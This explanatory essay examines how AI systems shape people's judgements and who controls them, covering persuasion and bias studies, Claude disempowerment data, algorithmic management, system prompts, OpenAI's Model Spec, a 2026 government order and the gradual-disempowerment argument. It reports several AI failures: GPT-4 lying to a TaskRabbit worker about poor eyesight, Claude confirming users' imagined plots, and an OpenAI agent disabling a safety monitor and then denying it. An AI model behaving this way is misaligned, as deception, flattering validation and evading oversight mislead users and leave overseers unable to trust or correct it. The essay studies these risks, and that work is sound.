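The person moves ten times as far as the model, so whichever side adapts less has more influence on the result. Where they meet depends only on the ratio between their rates, so at 1% and 0.1% they would meet at the same point, but much later. If the model didn't adapt at all, the person would end up at 100, however slowly they moved. Engineers kept retraining the filter's model on the reviewers' verdicts, but most chatbot users can't expect a model to be retrained on theirs, because a developer trains one model for millions of people and a single person's views hardly affect it.

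The sum doesn't show whether the person is better off. If 100 is the right answer, they have learned something. The sum also doesn't show where the model's position came from, and the developer may have chosen it.

The example also leaves out other people, who can change the result completely. If at each step the person also moves 5% of the way back towards friends who always stay at 0, the person gets only as far as about 59, after some two dozen steps. The person and the model then both drift very slowly towards 0. A few stubborn friends can therefore matter more than the model in the long run, as long as the person keeps listening to them.

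### Learning a model's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how far people's judgements move towards a model's. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

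The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. When the researchers used correct answers and switched 3% of them to create the same slight bias, the network's bias stayed at 3%. When they used random answers with that bias, it answered "more sad" every time. Always giving the more common answer is the best strategy when there is no other information, just as always betting on heads wins most often with a coin that lands heads 53% of the time.

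A new group of 50 people first judged the faces on their own and showed almost no bias. Then, for each set of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers became more biased over time, rising from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased, and they changed their minds in only 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who saw the network's. Some of this difference came from people believing the answers were a network's, since the bias still grew, but by less, when the researchers passed the network off as another person.

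The network never adapted to this second group, so the experiment showed bias passing from people to a model and on to other people, but not back to the model. Nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts. The same process can also improve people's judgment. In another task, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one had, although the two effects were equally large. If people generally notice good influence more than bad, asking them whether a model has misled them won't reveal much.

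A designer's choices can determine how a model shifts people's decisions. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose traits for male and female characters with help from a simulated AI. Their choices became more stereotyped when its recommendations reinforced gender stereotypes, and the pattern reversed when its recommendations challenged them.

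### Changing people's minds on purpose

Models can be very persuasive when people agree to a debate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In a separate test, it raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

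The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the researchers then coached the debaters and limited the AI to human length and speed, the two were equally persuasive.

People don't usually open a chatbot to have a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 Americans use a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of them got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Over the next eight weeks, this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open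 debate with a chatbot moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations. In a referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and the open debate would have shifted it by 21 points.

The subject of the hidden campaign never came up for 40% of the people it was meant to persuade, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This is convincing for subjects that users seldom raise, but less so for questions they bring to a chatbot themselves, such as how to vote on a ballot measure. In an earlier part of the same study, participants had to discuss social media with a chatbot. Hidden instructions to present social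 media positively moved their views by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. A company that can influence what people discuss with its chatbot could therefore shift opinions more than the main result suggests.

Warnings can make people more resistant to true claims as well as false ones. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and defend the consensus among economists, so the warning probably helped people keep a mistaken belief.

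### Writing with a model

A model can also change what people say without being told to persuade them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. About half of the 55 had the model write a large part of the essay. Their essays were nearly 70% more likely to remain neutral, and they more often felt the result was less creative and not in their own voice. But they chose how heavily to use the model, and people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

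A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They had three models revise the same drafts using the same comments. The models changed the meaning more than the students had, and they all pushed the essays in a similar direction. This happened even when they were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. The corrected version added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages.

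*Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people who wrote with an opinionated assistant that offered suggestions as they typed. The writers put less effort into recalling ideas and more into judging and developing the assistant's. In Ashby's terms, the assistant produced the shortlist. Each writer may still benefit. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a finding by Doshi and Hauser that AI-generated ideas led to better stories but also made different writers' stories more alike. No single writer would notice the similarity, because it shows only when someone compares the stories.

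AI doesn't always make writing more alike. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 students study an unfamiliar technical subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Those who could use AI wrote better essays that were no more alike than the others'. On tests taken without AI, they also scored 7 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 4 points higher a week later. But the benefits faded for the small group who had used AI mainly to write the essay for them. The essays may have stayed varied because the students were explaining facts rather than giving opinions, and because about 30% of those with access to AI didn't use it.

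### Handing over personal decisions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to see how often people hand important decisions to a chatbot in ordinary life, which experiments can't show. The paper calls a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their moral judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS isn't disempowered in this sense, and neither is someone who sensibly follows a doctor's advice.

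To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read and rate the conversations. A small model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated how likely the rest were to disempower the user. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, users described elaborate plots against them and Claude repeatedly told them the plots were real.

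Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting people. In 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), users had taken actions that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

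These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that posed a severe risk to the user's view of reality. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, by far the most popular subject.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk of disempowering the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had come to believe something false. Users were less satisfied when they had already acted and regretted it. Training a model to please its users may therefore encourage disempowerment. However, when the researchers tested one of Anthropic's models for scoring answers, it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers much.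 *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises related findings from a 2026 article in *Science*, in which flattering answers made people trust and depend on AI more and less willing to repair conflicts with others.

The rates for Claude are rough estimates. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision and never told Claude. They also could only infer what users valued. The two lead authors worked at Anthropic, which made both the chatbot and the models that rated it. Other chatbots have different users and may behave differently. The risky conversations seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes from users who chose to give feedback, and the researchers couldn't determine its cause.

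### One extreme case

*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes in detail how Cheng handed over decisions to a language model. In February 2026, Cheng spent about three days writing instructions to turn a commercial model into a "second brain". The instructions included a long description of Cheng's values, attachments and self-image. After finishing them overnight, Cheng told a friend that the system "can think for me, it can reflect for me".

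The next day, Cheng asked another friend for criticism because it would not come from an AI. Cheng then had the system write the reply without telling the friend, who noticed something robotic about it. During a shared-screen session, a third person saw Cheng stop answering and type that person's words into the model instead. Cheng understood what was happening and described it accurately at the time, but used that understanding to defend the arrangement. The first clear recovery came after a night's sleep with the help of medication. Cheng went back to the system several times before losing interest in it.

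Cheng and Song partly blame how the system separated emotional material from analysis. The system instructed the model to ignore the personal description in some modes, but the description was still in the text the model was processing. Every piece of that text has some effect on a standard language model's calculation, but this doesn't show that the effect was large enough to change Cheng's behaviour. A later version that started a new conversation for each mode caused no similar trouble, though by then Cheng had slept and knew the danger.

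A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens or what causes it. Cheng was both the subject and the main author, and Song, one of the two outside observers, became the co-author. Cheng has a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and had gone without sleep, so a manic episode could explain some or all of what happened. Cheng and Song acknowledge this and don't claim that the same would happen to a typical user.

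### Influence, dependence and command

Cheng could have closed the program at any time without a penalty, while a warehouse worker who ignores the company's software may lose their job. Different words help distinguish these situations. A model influences a person if changing its outputs would change what the person thinks or does. A person depends on a model if they would do much worse without it. Software commands a person if somebody will penalise them for disobeying it.

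A traveller may depend on a translation app that has no effect on their opinions. Yasseri and colleagues point out that employees may have to follow a system's recommendations even if they distrust it. The intervention test can detect influence, and the removal test can detect dependence. We can test for command by looking at what happens to people who refuse to follow the recommendations.

A model can keep influencing people after it is taken away, so removing it is a poor test of its influence. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado and others in which pairs of people steered robotic vehicles by remote control and had to avoid each other. Automatic steering made them less likely to take turns giving way, and the effect continued after the researchers switched the steering off.

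How much power a model has over workers depends more on the organisation's rules than on the model itself. Yasseri and colleagues imagine software that recommends how to share out work. In one workplace, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same software's recommendations are the default assignments and employees have to justify any departure from them, which gives the software much more power.

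### Software as a manager

In 2015 Min Kyung Lee, Laura Dabbish and colleagues published interviews with 21 drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. They introduced the term "algorithmic management" for software that does a manager's job. Each company's app offered trips to nearby drivers, who had about 15 seconds to accept, and passengers rated the driver afterwards. Drivers who turned down too many trips, or whose average rating fell below about 4.6 out of 5, risked losing access to the app. Each trip also supplied data that could improve the software, much like the forms of capture Mühlhoff described.

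Drivers had some control. Some turned the app off near areas where they didn't want to work, so it couldn't offer them a trip they would be penalised for refusing. But it was hard to negotiate with the app, which recorded only that a driver hadn't accepted a trip. A human dispatcher can hear that a driver has a sick child at home and send someone else.

Warehouse software can time work in much more detail. A December 2023 decision by the French data protection authority describes how Amazon's French warehouses used data from workers' hand-held scanners. One indicator flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, a possible sign of carelessness. Others recorded when a scanner had been inactive for between one and ten minutes, or for ten minutes or more.

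Software can also start the process of firing workers. In 2019 The Verge published documents in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations over productivity without input from supervisors. In a little over a year, Amazon had fired about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity. The company said supervisors could override the system, but that doesn't show how often they did.

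The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, limits this kind of management in companies such as Uber that organise work through an app or website. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. They must presume that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor or make decisions about them, and may not process data on their emotional state or private conversations.

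Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer. Because of automation bias, the person who signs a dismissal might simply accept the software's recommendation. To prevent this, platforms must give overseers the training and authority to override automated decisions, and may not punish them for doing so. The directive doesn't cover ordinary warehouses whose employees work under similar software.

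### The reverse centaur

The writer Cory Doctorow reverses the chess term "centaur" and calls a person who serves as a machine's assistant a "reverse centaur". His example is a delivery driver in a van with cameras that check where the driver is looking. Software sets the route and the pace, and the company needs the driver mainly because the van can't yet drive itself or carry a parcel to the door. The van is an example of what Licklider called a "humanly extended machine".

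The same model can produce either arrangement. Doctorow imagines a hospital that buys software for detecting tumours. If its radiologists examine each scan as before and take another look when the software disagrees, they work more slowly but may miss fewer tumours. If the hospital instead dismisses most of them and has the rest approve the software's results at high speed, those who remain become reverse centaurs. Doctorow thinks they would be there largely to take the blame, and borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for this role.

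A person isn't a reverse centaur just because they answer a machine's requests. Waymo's remote assistants respond when a car requests advice, much as a doctor responds to a pager. It matters more whether the person can take the time they need, refuse a bad request and get the arrangement changed. A machine can set people's pace without AI or a computer, as the conveyor did for the men who filled it in the coal mines that Trist and Bamforth studied. Software can also time and rate each person separately.

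### Agents that hire people

An AI agent can also assign work to people outside the company that runs it. Programs already did this through Mechanical Turk, but a programmer had written the tasks they sent. An agent can work out for itself what it needs a person to do.

In 2023, researchers testing OpenAI's GPT-4 had it get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to help with a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4, though many reports made it sound as though the model had planned and carried out the whole scheme. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude could email a partner company, Andon Labs, to ask for workers to restock the shelves, but those workers were also helping to run the experiment.

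RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people for physical tasks. A Wired reporter who signed up that month was offered publicity work for AI start-ups. An agent can therefore describe a task, message a worker and arrange payment if someone gives it an account and some money. The number of sign-ups doesn't show how many jobs agents commissioned without a person choosing the task. An agent can't own money or be an employer in its own right, so any power it has over a worker comes from the person or company that pays.

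### Who benefits, and whose goals are they?

People often gain from letting a model direct them. The students who used AI as a tutor learned more, and people who saw an accurate algorithm's answers made better judgements of their own. Travellers who follow a good navigation app through a strange city don't lose control if they get where they wanted to go. Even workers under algorithmic management may benefit from parts of it. The economists Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger found in 2016 that Uber drivers had a passenger in the car for a larger share of their working time than taxi drivers did, partly because the app matched drivers with passengers better.

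Users' approval is weak evidence of such gains, because Claude's users liked many of the conversations that put them at risk. Asking them later, when they know how things turned out, would be better. Efficiency isn't enough to show that workers benefit either, because the company may keep the savings or pass them on to customers.

Another reply is that managers, not the software, direct the workers, because managers choose the software's goals. This is largely true of the warehouse timers. If managers raised the ten-minute limit to twenty, the software would flag fewer people, so the timers pass the intervention test for control by managers. Yasseri and colleagues likewise hold that responsibility remains with the people and organisations that set up, run and oversee such systems.

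The reply is weaker when managers set only a broad goal. The legal scholar Veena Dubal has described drivers who suspected that their app offered them different pay than it offered others for similar work. Suppose a company trains a system to fill every trip as cheaply as possible, and it learns to offer less to drivers who have already worked ten hours because they will accept less. None of the managers decided to pay tired drivers less, and they might not know it was happening. They would still be responsible for the result, because they chose the goal and could have checked the offers. To find out how much of the pattern came from that goal, someone would have to change the goal and compare the offers, which drivers can't do without the company's help.

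## Who controls the system as a whole?

The managers of a ride-hailing company choose its software's goal, but others limit their choice. The company may rent its model from a developer, and a government may ban some uses of it. A single chatbot answer can show how these powers combine.

### Tracing one answer

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot on one of OpenAI's models. A customer asks whether she should move her savings to a rival that pays more interest. The chatbot describes the bank's own accounts and says it can't compare them with anyone else's.

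The customer chose the subject of the conversation. The bank wrote the system prompt, which restricts the chatbot to the bank's products, and OpenAI trained the model to obey such restrictions. The bank's lawyers may have asked for this restriction because of the laws on financial advice. The customer sees only the answer, so she can't tell whether it was limited by the law, a sales tactic or the model's abilities.

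OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority. Hard rules are at the top. Neither a company such as the bank nor a user can override them, which is why a model should refuse to help make a bomb. Instructions from companies come next, then those from users. Many of the other rules are defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else. For example, a model shouldn't normally insult its users, but it generally should if a user asks for a roast. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can override them.

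The version of 29 October 2026 groups this guidance under five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects. The new version also includes more guidance on what a model should do when a person seems to be making a mistake. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. It must also support people who try to correct it or shut it down.

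OpenAI therefore limits what the bank can decide, and the bank limits what the customer can get. But a model may not follow a published rule, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Training may lag behind the text, can't cover every situation, and sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports a case that OpenAI disclosed the week before the October revision, in which an agent built by the company disabled a monitor meant to keep it safe and later claimed it hadn't.

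Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final text. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public comments, but the public has no vote. The company also decided not to have its models pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because it would have to judge moral questions for everyone who uses them. The hard rules still require the company to make some of these judgments, but far fewer.

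### What goes into a system prompt

The bank can change its instructions much faster than OpenAI can retrain a model. An employee can edit a system prompt in a minute, and later conversations will follow the new version. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces edits that xAI made to the prompt of its chatbot Grok during one week of July 2025, the month when Grok produced racist messages. On 9 July, xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. It added a similar instruction on 12 July. Three days later, it told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. The company publishes these prompts, but people who only used Grok would have had to guess why its answers changed.

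OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover the bank, and its customer might well want to know what the bank's system prompt contains.

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 such prompts to find out what they usually contain. The prompts came from companies' publications and popular online collections, which include leaked prompts. The researchers read 41 closely and sorted the instructions into themes, then used a language model to help extend the analysis to the rest. They identified seven topics, such as the AI's role, its style of communication and its safety rules. Most of the prompts (1,107) came from custom chatbots built for a single purpose, so the collection is a better guide to those than to the best-known products.

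They then showed real examples to 109 people. About 43% already knew that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected it and 12% had no idea. Although 73% accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks, 89% wanted at least some transparency, including 21% who said it depended on the situation. About 79% wanted a way to influence the prompts, but only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction. One participant wrote, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI". Setting preferences (20%) and choosing among preset options (15%) were more popular.

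The participants had just read an explanation of system prompts, and more than three-quarters of them used AI at least several times a week, so the survey can't show how many ordinary customers would look at a prompt. But it suggests that people want to know the rules more than they want to write them. If the bank published its prompt, the customer would learn that the bank had forbidden comparisons. She still couldn't remove the restriction, but she could ask a different chatbot.

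### The state's power to stop a model

A government can override everyone in this chain. On 12 June 2026, the US administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it would have to switch off both models for every customer to comply. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns. The government lifted the ban on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

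For nearly three weeks, the government had complete control over whether anyone could use these models, but it didn't choose their outputs. It was like the IT department that could cut off an email agent but not improve its replies. The threat of another order may have more influence than the order itself did, because it gives developers a reason to change their next models in advance. The order also took the models away from people in other countries, who can't vote in American elections. Businesses could presumably switch to another developer's model, so controlling one company's products didn't give the government control of AI in general.

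In the bank's case, the different powers look like this.

| | What they can change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The subject, and some of the style | She can't see the system prompt |
| Bank | Topics, tone and point of view, within minutes | OpenAI's hard rules, and the law |
| OpenAI | The model's general behaviour, through training | Models don't always learn what OpenAI intends |
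| Government | Which uses are legal, and whether the model is available | It mostly has to act through companies |

### When nobody has to answer

Suppose the bank's software closes the customer's account. The employee who answers the phone says the system made the decision and staff can't reverse it. The bank says it relied on a model from a reputable supplier, and the supplier says the bank chose how to use the model. The account stays closed even though the employee, the bank and the supplier may all be telling the truth.

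In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which nobody can be made to answer for a decision. One of his examples, which does not involve AI, is from 1999, when the airline KLM killed 440 squirrels in a shredder at Amsterdam's airport because they had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following government instructions, and whoever wrote those instructions had presumably not considered a case involving hundreds of healthy animals.

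Davies explains this as a broken feedback loop. People harmed by a decision can complain only to someone who can't change the rule, and their complaints never reach anyone who can. Cory Doctorow borrows the term for a person who takes the blame, but Davies's version doesn't require anyone to take it.

Some of these arrangements are useful. An official who can't make exceptions can't take bribes for them, and a doctor who follows a fixed rule for allocating kidneys doesn't have to face each family's pleas. But somebody wrote and approved those rules, and a court or a journalist can find out who. If a trained model closed the account, there may be no written rule behind the decision for anyone to defend.

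The law can partly fix this by deciding who is accountable. The EU's Court of Justice did so in the SCHUFA case when it held that producing a credit score could itself be a decision. But naming someone isn't enough if that person can't change the model or the rule, because the customer will probably receive the same letter next year.

### Is a system's purpose what it does?

Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician who applied Ashby's ideas to management, said that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in claiming that its purpose was to do something it constantly failed to do. The official purpose of the Dutch tax authority's risk model was to find fraud and error. An investigator following Beer's rule would look instead at what happened to families year after year.

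The usual objection is that Beer's rule confuses effects with aims. The writer Scott Alexander pointed out in 2025 that, by this rule, the purpose of a hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients is to cure two-thirds of them. The order of June 2026 is another counterexample. Its wording covered only foreigners, but the way Anthropic had to comply cut off its American customers as well.

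Beer's word "constantly" excludes accidents that happen once, but not the hospital's failure to cure some of its patients every year. A better version of the rule would use William Powers's test of whether the system restores a result after someone disturbs it. If the hospital found a treatment that cured nine-tenths of its patients, nobody there would try to return to two-thirds. But suppose an engineer at the bank removed the ban on comparisons, and the sales department had it restored within a month. Keeping customers from comparing accounts would then be one of the bank's goals, regardless of its mission statement.

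An organisation can have a goal in this sense without anyone choosing it. For example, if a company automatically replaced any pricing software that earned less than the previous version, an engineer could stop the software from paying tired drivers less, but the next update might restore the lower pay. This possibility matters to the argument that people could lose control of whole societies without machines rebelling.

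### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could slowly lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Most other warnings about losing control of AI involve a system that deceives people and seizes power. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers, so both have to treat people at least well enough to keep them working and buying.

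If AI takes over the work, institutions lose this second reason to serve people. Suppose a government collects 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on people's work. If a tenth of the workers strike for a year, it loses about 8 billion. If AI did most of the work and only 10 billion came from taxes on people's work, the same strike would cost 1 billion, which the government might decide it can afford. The companies that run the AI would then pay most of the taxes, so their threat to leave would be far more serious. At first, therefore, people in general lose power to the owners of machines, not to the machines themselves.

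The same could happen with force. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey, and revolutions have succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. A dictator with an army of autonomous weapons might never face such a refusal.

Kulveit and colleagues think that these changes reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and influencing public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Competition puts pressure even on companies that would rather keep their staff, because rivals that replace theirs may drive them out of business. If states and companies are already artificial agents, as Christian List and David Runciman think, the danger is that these agents will stop needing the people they are made of. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become permanent, and might even lead to human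 extinction if people could no longer secure the resources they need.

### Objections to the argument

New technology has usually made people better off, and past predictions that machines would make workers useless were wrong. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people benefited because economies and states still needed them. No modern economy has yet managed without human labour, so history provides only a partial test of this explanation.

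States funded by oil are the nearest comparison, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many are undemocratic, which supports the argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state can keep serving people after it becomes less dependent on their taxes. Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet rich countries spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to be old one day. Both cases suggest that explicit influence can survive on its own for a long time, although Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except the oil revenue.

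Some critics expect people to notice what is happening and stop it, but one reply is that the institutions they would use are changing too. If voters wanted to protect human jobs, for instance, they would have to win against companies that were growing richer and could pay for more persuasion. That makes resistance harder but not hopeless. Nineteenth-century factory owners also had money and newspapers, and parliaments still limited working hours. But workers then could strike, and Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to lose their effect.

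Another objection is that none of this matters if every AI system does what its user wants, because people will still be giving the orders. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. For example, the managers of ten companies might all prefer to keep their staff, but any company that did so alone would lose its customers. An obedient AI system in each company would help replace the staff as efficiently as possible. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and obedience doesn't solve it. Good AI advisers might also help the managers negotiate and enforce an agreement, but the companies and their governments would have to want one before they lost the power to make it.

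People could also keep their influence by owning the machines. A citizen with shares in AI companies would have an income without a job and might be richer than before. But most people own few or no shares, so governments would have to redistribute them. Ownership also lasts only as long as a state enforces it, which again raises the question of why the state would keep doing so.

The argument describes ways people could lose control. Some of the early steps are already visible, such as companies using AI for work that staff used to do, but nobody has shown that the later steps follow.

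### Checks, votes and limits on delegation

One remedy is to divide power among institutions that can stop each other. A regulator can audit the bank, a court can overrule the regulator, and a parliament can change the law that the court applies. None of them has to know the right answer in advance, as long as somebody with different interests examines each decision. The June order shows the strength of this remedy, because the government could stop a powerful company at once. It also shows a gap, because Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the restrictions ended after a review by the Commerce Department, which is part of the same administration.

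Checks also become weaker if the bank, the regulator and the court all rely on the same model, because they are likely to miss the same problems. The institutions would need different models, or people who could reach a view without one. They would also need to work quickly, since a regulator who takes a year over each case can do little about software that changes every week.

Democratic control goes further, because voters can help choose the goals as well as prevent abuses. People also keep their votes whether or not they are economically useful, so elections are the best protection against the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But an election combines hundreds of issues in one choice and comes only every few years. Models may influence how people vote, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to keep elections fair. Democratic control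 over a developer also excludes users in other countries. For example, a Kenyan who uses an American chatbot can't vote for the government that regulates it.

A third remedy is to forbid people to delegate certain decisions to machines. The EU already requires a human to decide whether to close a platform worker's account. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar limits, including human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI systems' ownership of assets. Forbidding delegation is the only one of the three remedies that directly preserves institutions' need for people, but automation bias makes it the easiest to turn into a formality.

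Limits on delegation also cost money. If one company must have a person approve every contract and its rival doesn't have to, the rival will be faster and probably cheaper. A limit therefore works best when every competitor has to obey it and outsiders can check that they do. That usually requires a law and a regulator or court to enforce it. A limit between countries requires a treaty, and a country that expects its rivals to cheat may refuse to sign.

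### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about how far people should delegate decisions to AI. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. Supporters argue that if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, keeping people in charge would be irrational or even unethical. They say people should likewise drive much less if self-driving cars prove safer.

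Mills also listed earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024, he described a future in which AI systems lead research projects and give orders to people, and suggested that AI might one day distribute economic resources, perhaps according to principles derived from human values. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

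Rivals objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. They can argue that people value making their own decisions as well as getting good results. A person who chooses a career badly has still lived their own life, which wouldn't be true if a machine had assigned them a better one. They can also argue that people who hand over a decision may lose the skill to take it back, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and would then depend on the system continuing to do what they want.

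Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he opposes letting AI govern, but distinguished this from letting it do a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more autonomy could save many lives. He added that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, or to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.

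He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

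Those remarks are compatible with his reply if they were all about tasks. Driving clearly is a task. Distributing a society's resources looks much more like governing, though he presented it only as one possible future. His charge against his rivals is partly fair, since OpenAI and Meta also build systems meant to work with less and less supervision. OpenAI can point to its rules on supporting human agency, but these cover how a model treats the people it works for and don't limit how much work a company may hand over to the model. These companies also compete, and Mills reports that some AI leaders feared such talk would add to a public backlash against the technology.

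Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a problem for both sides, because it implies that people could hand over government one task at a time. A ministry might let AI draft its regulations, then estimate their effects, then choose which drafts the minister sees. Each step would delegate a single task, and the minister would still sign every regulation. The handover would happen without anyone voting for it, and even an executive who opposed handovers could have sold the ministry the software for every step.

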